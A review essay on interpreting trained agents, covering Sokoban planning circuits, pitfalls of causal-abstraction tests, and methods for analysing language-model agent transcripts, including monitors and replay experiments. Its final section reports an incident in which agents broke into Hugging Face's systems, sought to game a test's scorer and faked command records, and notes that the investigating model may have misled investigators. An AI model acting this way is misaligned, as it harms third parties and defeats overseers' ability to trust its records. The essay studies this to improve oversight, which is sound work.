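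Editing the box channels changed the move in 86.3% of cases, and editing the agent channels changed it in 53.2%. Edits using the corresponding probes had changed it in 82.5% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had mixed the channels the network uses with others that only correlate with them. This is convincing for the agent's direction, but the difference for boxes is within the margin of error. The probe scores also came from hard levels, while the later paper uses medium levels unless otherwise stated.

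Editing the channels that hold the next action worked in 98.9% to 99.7% of cases. However, these channels come just before the output, so editing them would probably work even in an agent with no plan.

The strongest part of this work explains how the plan forms. The network's weights act like a rule that extends a route by one square. If the "right" channel is high on one square, the weights raise it on the next square to the right. Similar weights extend routes backward from targets and around corners. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which travel back along a route and erase it. Where two directions compete on a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the weights between two competing directions, both routes stayed active.

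The agent tends to take the shorter of two routes because routes grow a few squares per tick, and the shorter one usually connects a box to a target first. Because each step reduces the agent's reward, one might conclude from its behaviour that it compares the routes' lengths, but the path channels do not record length. The researchers used their knowledge of this mechanism to make the agent take the longer route. They also strengthened the extension weights by a factor of 1.4, after which the agent solved a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

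They studied one network in detail and found the same kinds of weights in four others that they trained from different random seeds. They could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, so their account of the network is incomplete.

### Starting from a trajectory summary

None of these three studies of the Sokoban network's internals began with a graph, state machine, formula or text that summarised its trajectories. Bush and colleagues chose their variables by thinking about what a planner would need. They judged methods that explain agents with example trajectories to be unsuitable because such methods do not examine the network's internals. The 2024 study adapted the same variables, and the 2025 study inspected the channels directly.

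*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, by Mini and colleagues in 2023, examined a trained agent's internals. The 2024 Sokoban paper lists it among studies of planning in simpler settings. According to that paper, researchers in these studies often looked for representations of the state or of particular concepts, not of plans.

The 2024 paper's study of "pacing" is the closest the Sokoban work comes to starting from trajectories. The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. In a graph of its movements, this would appear as a pointless loop, and an analyst might call it hesitation. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the agent was gaining time to plan, and tested this in several ways on 13,702 loops.

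Most loops began in the first five steps of a level. On the hard levels, the researchers compared steps inside loops with steps at the same point in other runs. The decoded plan was worse when a loop began, with an F1 score of 51 compared with 68 elsewhere, but it then improved about 60% faster per step. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers made the agent wait just as it was about to start a loop, it usually continued as if it had completed the loop. In at least 60% of levels, its path matched the original for 30 steps or more.

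These experiments test a claim about mechanism drawn from a pattern in the trajectories. The waiting experiments show that the agent needs the time it spends pacing, not the movement, and the probes link that time to the plan. Editing the plan would test the claim further. For example, one could supply a finished plan at the start and check whether the agent still paces.

In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) connect a graph of behaviour to a network in another way. They combine a policy with an exact model of its environment to build the Markov chain of states the policy can reach. They then label the states relevant to a safety requirement and measure which neurons tend to be active together in each labelled set. These correlations might suggest where to look for a safety-related variable, but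 they do not show which neurons affect the agent's actions.

Researchers have therefore mostly not tested whether trajectory summaries lead them to the variables a network uses. The state machines that Koul and colleagues extracted would be a good place to start, because their method already links each machine state to a set of hidden states. A researcher could swap hidden states between two runs of the original network and check whether the agent continues as the machine predicts. Functional pruning cannot replace this test, because it changes the extracted machine and not the original network.

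### When an edit creates the effect

A large edit can push a network into a state it never enters on its own. In the 2024 Sokoban study, edits that were too strong made the agent act at random, while weak ones often had no effect. Swapping values between real runs reduces this problem but can still combine values that never occur together.

Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that an edit may activate a dormant pathway and so change the output as predicted, even though the explanation describes a mechanism that the network does not ordinarily use. Wu and colleagues replied that such an explanation can still help people predict and control the network. That reply is fair if prediction and control are the goal, but successful control isn't enough to show how the network normally works.

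*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how an edit can also join two unrelated variables. In its example, a language model has an unused neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female, and a signal elsewhere that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. Gender has no effect on the verb, but a swap can make it appear to.

An example with invented numbers shows how. Let *g* be −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and let *n* be −1 for a singular verb and above 0 for a plural one. Methods that search for a variable often first convert the network's values into new coordinates. Suppose these are *g* and *n* − 1.5*g*. For "the man", the second coordinate is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. If we change *g* to 1, for "the woman", and keep the second coordinate at 0.5, converting back gives *n* = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. The model then writes "are" instead of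 "is" because of a link between gender and the verb that the conversion created.

An ordinary run exposes this mistake, because the unedited model also writes "is" after "the woman". It therefore helps to change the variable in the input as well as inside the network. Ordinary runs can't distinguish two variables that always change together in the available inputs, as the wall and the step count do in the original corridor. Sutter and colleagues found misleading links of this kind in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using only linear conversions.

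### Several mechanisms that pass the same test

Suppose a network computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network might check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it might check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accept either. These algorithms give the same output through different intermediate steps. One might expect an internal test to show which one the network uses.

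In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this expectation on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or" perfectly. They searched it for parts that could do the whole task alone and found 85. The neurons in each part had, on average, about 536 interpretations that fitted the data. They also started from two candidate algorithms, looked for matching neurons, and found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

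There are so many interpretations partly because such a network has only four basic inputs. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 1 when both are. The neuron computes "or" if an analyst treats values above 0.25 as "true", and "and" if the cutoff is 0.75, and both readings fit every input.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four functions. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

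The result from Méloux and colleagues does not establish how many explanations would fit a large network performing a rich task, where each explanation has to account for many more inputs. Some of the alternatives may also be compatible, because a network could compute the same intermediate step in two places. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the alternatives to one.

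They describe two ways to respond. One is to accept several explanations, provided that each predicts behaviour or helps people control it. The other is to set stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network or pass several different kinds of test. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not necessarily show where in the network each variable is represented.

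### Mappings that do the work themselves

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test is uninformative if researchers may use any mapping, however complicated, between a network and an algorithm. Under fairly weak conditions, any network can then be matched to any algorithm. These conditions include that different inputs produce different internal states and that the internal states can produce every output.

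Roughly, this is because a flexible enough mapping can recover the original input from the internal state, run the algorithm itself, and produce a new internal state that leads to the required output. The network then passes the test because of what the mapping computes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) relates the theorem to an older philosophical worry that, without limits on the mapping, almost anything could count as carrying out any computation.

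Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that this is also a problem in practice. They tested language models with random weights on a task that requires working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. With complicated mappings, these untrained models reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. The models are in effect a null baseline, so the test should not have given them a high score.

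One response is to allow only linear mappings, for which the theorem does not hold. But a linear test would miss any variables that the network stores in more complicated ways, and the 2026 work on gender and verbs shows that linear mappings can also mislead. Another response is to examine how complicated the mapping has to be. In the experiments on language models, simpler mappings were enough as training progressed, so needing a complicated one may be a warning sign. Researchers can also fix the type of mapping in advance, test the mapping on new inputs, and run the same search on an untrained copy of the network.

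The Sokoban path channels are less vulnerable to these objections than most probe results, because reading a single channel requires no trained mapping. The explanation also covers the weights that build the plan, and it led to changes that worked on routes and board sizes outside the original tests. Another account of the same weights might still fit, especially for the channels that nobody has interpreted, but it would have to explain those results too.

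## Summarising the runs of language-model agents

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models to use tools. Such a model might receive a bug report, search a program's files, edit one of them, run the tests, and repeat these steps until it submits a fix. Each step consists of written reasoning, a command, and the text that the command returns. People can understand this text, but there is far too much of it to read. According to *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, the record of one run can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

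That record, the *transcript*, is also the agent's memory. At each step, the model receives the transcript so far and writes the next part. A log of everything the model received therefore contains all the information it had from earlier steps. The log may omit the state of the files and services that the agent uses.

The same model produces a language-model agent's written reasoning and its actions, and the reasoning may leave out whatever determined an action. An analyst should treat the reasoning as another series in the log and test it like the others, even though it reads like an explanation of each action.

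### Labelling the steps

Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, studied three bug-fixing agents: RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands. They sampled 40 runs of each agent, about 10 of them successful, which gave 2,822 steps in total. They split each step into a thought, an action and a result. They then gave each action one of eight labels, such as "explore", "generate fix" or "run tests", and left out the 8.3% that fitted none. One researcher assigned the labels and discussed doubtful cases with colleagues. The paper mentions checking agreement between annotators but reports no score.

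Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, automated the labelling to analyse 4,000 runs. They combined two frameworks, SWE-agent and OpenHands, with four language models and gave each combination the same 500 real bugs. A framework is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. The labels were three phases: locating the bug (L), patching the code (P) and validating the patch (V). Two researchers and a language model first assigned phases to each type of action. For types that could belong to several phases, they used a rule based on context. For example, running a test counts as locating the bug before the agent's first patch and as validation after it.

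The program then draws a graph with a node for each distinct action and an arrow for each step, and shortens the run to a string of phases. In one example, two models fixed the same bug with similar patches. One run became L₅P₅LPV, meaning five locating actions, five patching actions, and then one each of locating, patching and testing. The other became L₆P, which shows that the agent never tested its patch.

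Fixed rules give the same labels every time, but these rules also partly determine the order of the labels. A test run counts as validation only after the agent has patched something, so validation will nearly always come after patching. If an analyst shuffled the actions in every run and applied the rules again, many runs would still appear to go from locating to patching to validating. The labels would show that the agents work in an orderly way only if this sequence were more common in the real runs than in the shuffled ones.

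Liu and colleagues also used simple rules to flag wasteful behaviour, such as long loops, and checked a 15% sample by hand. None of the patterns flagged in the validation phase turned out to be wasteful.

### Comparing successful and failed runs

Bouzenia and Pradel counted sequences of four consecutive labels. RepairAgent's failed runs often contained "generate fix" several times in a row, while its successful runs alternated fixes with exploring or explaining. RepairAgent repeated its previous action unchanged in 11.3% of pairs of consecutive actions in failed runs and 5.3% in successful ones.

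Some differences between runs come from the framework rather than the model's choices. RepairAgent's failed runs averaged 40 steps and its successful ones 22, because the framework stops only when it finds a fix or reaches its 40-step limit. AutoCodeRover never tests its patches because its designers left that step out, but a reader looking at a graph of its runs might wrongly conclude that the model was careless.

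Liu and colleagues found that failed runs generally had larger graphs with more loops. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4, which searched and tested extensively whether or not it succeeded. Graphs were also larger for bugs that take people longer to fix. Difficulty is therefore a confounder, because a hard bug can both lengthen a run and make it fail. The next table partly controls for difficulty by including only bugs that people fix in under 15 minutes. It shows the main sequence of phases shared by SWE-agent's runs, ignoring how long each phase lasted.

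| Model | Bug fixed | Bug not fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral | L P V | L P V P V |
| DeepSeek-V3 | L P V | L P V P V |
| DeepSeek-R1 | L P V | L P V |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | L P V L V L | L P V L V |

With two of the models, failed runs contained an extra round of patching and testing. This extra round may be a result of failure rather than its cause, since an agent whose first patch fails has reason to write another. With DeepSeek-R1, the sequence of steps doesn't distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

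It would be better to compare many runs of the same agent on the same bug, which keeps the difficulty constant. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) describes a tool that aligns two runs and marks the actions that are missing from one or in a different order. The point where a successful run and a failed run first differ would be a good place to intervene.

Liu and colleagues did intervene during runs, using a monitor that draws the graph as the agent works and sends a warning when it detects a problem, such as signs that the agent may be stuck looking for the bug. If the agent tries to submit an untested patch, the monitor blocks the action and takes the run back one step. They tested the monitor on 86 cases in which the agent had repeatedly gone wrong, and report that the agent fixed 11.9% more bugs on average. They also report that 94.1% of the runs no longer had problems, but this is a weaker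 result because the monitor blocks some of the problems it counts.

The increase in fixed bugs is good evidence that the warnings help. It doesn't show that loops caused the earlier failures, because any message telling the agent to reconsider might have helped. Sending the same warnings at random steps would distinguish between these explanations.

### Using language models to read transcripts

Counting phases ignores most of the text in a transcript. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system from the research organisation Transluce that uses language models to search, summarise and cluster transcripts. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a workflow in which a model first answers a question about each transcript separately, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. A second step groups the answers by cause.

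The labels depend on how precisely the behaviour is defined. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a Transluce researcher observes that even people struggle to agree on what counts as sycophancy. A language model can apply a vague definition thousands of times without revealing that it is vague. Two people should therefore label a sample independently, and the analyst should report how often they agree with each other and with the model. The model may also add details that the log doesn't support, as SySLLM did when describing smaller agents, so each label should come with the steps that justify it.

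Searching and clustering produce hypotheses about why agents fail. *Introducing Docent* acknowledges that firm conclusions require counterfactual experiments, and that little infrastructure existed for running them.

### Replaying a run from an edited step

Because the transcript is the agent's memory, a tester can stop a run at any step, change one piece of text and let the model continue. This is much harder with a recurrent network, because its memory is not stored as text.

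Suppose a coding agent submits its patch after receiving the message "all tests passed". According to one summary, it submits because the tests passed. According to another, it submits after two test runs whatever the result. To test these explanations, the tester restores the files to their state at that step, changes the message to report a failed test, and runs the model 50 times because its output is partly random. The tester also runs it 50 times from the original transcript and 50 times with the message reworded but its meaning unchanged.

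| Message the agent receives | Submits, if it responds to the result | Submits, if it counts test runs |
|---|---|---|
| All tests passed (original) | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Every test succeeded (reworded) | 44 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| One test failed (edited) | 4 of 50 | 44 of 50 |

These numbers are invented, but a real experiment could distinguish the two explanations just as clearly. The rewording matters because a model might react to any unfamiliar text.

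If the agent runs the tests again after the edit, they will pass and contradict the message. The tester should therefore score only the next action or break the program so that the tests really fail. The experiment also requires the same version of the model, the same instructions and a copy of every service the agent used. A website that has changed since the original run can alter the outcome by itself.

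A tester can edit the agent's reasoning in the same way. If the agent wrote that the bug is in one file, the tester can change the filename to another and see which file the agent opens. This won't work if the framework removes old reasoning from the transcript before the model chooses its next action.

### Stated reasoning as evidence

Bouzenia and Pradel judged that the action matched the thought before it in 96% to 99% of steps, depending on the agent. The thoughts are therefore good predictions of the actions, but a matching thought may not explain the action. For example, "I will run the tests" matches the action of running the tests but gives no reason for running them.

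Mismatches were more common in failed runs. Bouzenia and Pradel write that even one can cause a failure, though they acknowledge elsewhere that their analysis doesn't establish causes. For RepairAgent, 12 of 30 failed runs contained a mismatch, compared with 1 of 10 successful runs. With so few runs, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. The failed runs also had nearly twice as many steps in which a mismatch could occur. Someone could test whether a mismatch caused a failure by replacing the mismatched action with one that fits the thought and replaying the rest of the run.

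Admoni (2026) warns in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* that fluent explanations can leave out what drives a decision, and reports that how well explanations match decisions is largely unrelated to how accurate the decisions are. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) examine a simple decision in more detail. The language model Qwen3-8B reads part of a group conversation, reasons in writing, and then either speaks or stays silent. Speaking is the right choice about 13% of the time.

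They first tested whether the decision depends on the reasoning. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Without any reasoning, this model speaks almost every time, so disrupting the reasoning pushes it towards speaking, regardless of what the reasoning contained. The 27.7% alone therefore doesn't show that the missing half determined those decisions. They take the difference of 12.6 percentage points between the two conditions as evidence that the content matters, and call the effect modest. Reasoning copied from a different conversation would be a stricter control than filler, because it would look more like the text the model normally writes.

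They also trained probes to predict whether the model would speak or stay silent. Each probe was scored by how often it ranked a case where the model spoke above one where it stayed silent, so guessing scores 0.5. Before the reasoning began, the probe scored 0.66, about the same as a program that saw only the conversation (0.63). The score had hardly improved three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, but reached 0.98 at the end. In this model, the decision apparently forms late in the reasoning, so the text is not just a justification for a choice the model had already made. In a version trained to answer without reasoning, a probe could predict the decision from the start, scoring 0.997.

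None of this shows that the model's stated reason is the one it used. Mendi and Bent sorted the stated reasons into five types, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept, and compared them with the type of help each conversation was written to require. The types matched 37.8% of the time. This rose to 42.5% after reinforcement learning, and to 47.4% when the training included a bonus for decisions that depended on the reasoning. The model became better at naming the right reason, but it could do that without using the reason to decide.

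Probes also could not settle whether the network held the reason it gave. When the stated type was wrong, a probe applied after the reasoning matched the stated type 40.4% of the time and the correct type 20.2%. But the network had already processed its own explanation by then, so the probe may only have detected the type stated in that text. Before the reasoning, the probe did not favour the stated type.

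The labels are also unreliable. A language model assigned the types, and two people who labelled 120 of the same explanations agreed only 38.3% of the time. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.21. Mendi and Bent conclude that small differences between the models' match rates are within the noise.

Mendi and Bent's experiments cover one small model making one kind of decision in synthetic conversations, and they don't yield a single rate at which stated reasons are true. Mendi and Bent have not yet edited the network's internal activity to test whether a represented reason affects the choice, but they list this as future work.

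### Inferring a motive from logs

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) investigates why, using the agents' logs. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days, along with one from Redwood Research.

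They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. To check how complete these records were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the steps that had produced them. They estimated that the records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than stealing answers. Many agents had impossible tasks and wrote openly about tricking the scorer. The conclusion also rests on the fact that they had already found a way to produce the required answers, so they had little need to steal them. They held back because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answers.

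METR describes its findings as preliminary and has less confidence in them than in its accounts of simpler incidents. There was too much text for people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents missed data, invented differences between datasets, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had also run on Sol, and METR couldn't rule out that Sol had deliberately misled the investigators.

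Definitions made a large difference here too. METR found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were about 50%, but they used looser criteria that included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. In about 7% of transcripts, agents had faked the record of a command. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't exclude subtler ones. The agents showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, and METR doesn't know why. This makes the reasoning more credible as a record of what they wrote, but not necessarily as an account of what caused their actions.

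Replaying the runs in a sealed simulation would test the motive directly. The tester could add a message that the scorer checks only the answer, then count how many agents still join the attack. If METR is right, most should submit their answers instead. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* includes an excerpt in which an agent declines to take part because it considers the activity malicious. This agent's run would also be worth replaying. Swapping parts of its transcript with those of an agent that joined might show why the two acted differently.

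METR could not run such tests on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. Sol was available, but its motives might differ from that model's.

Replays also can't show how training produced the behaviour, since they use the model as it is. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants fuller investigations, which it expects could take weeks or months, to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. One way to find out would be to replay the same transcripts with copies of the model saved at different stages of training and see when it first misbehaves.
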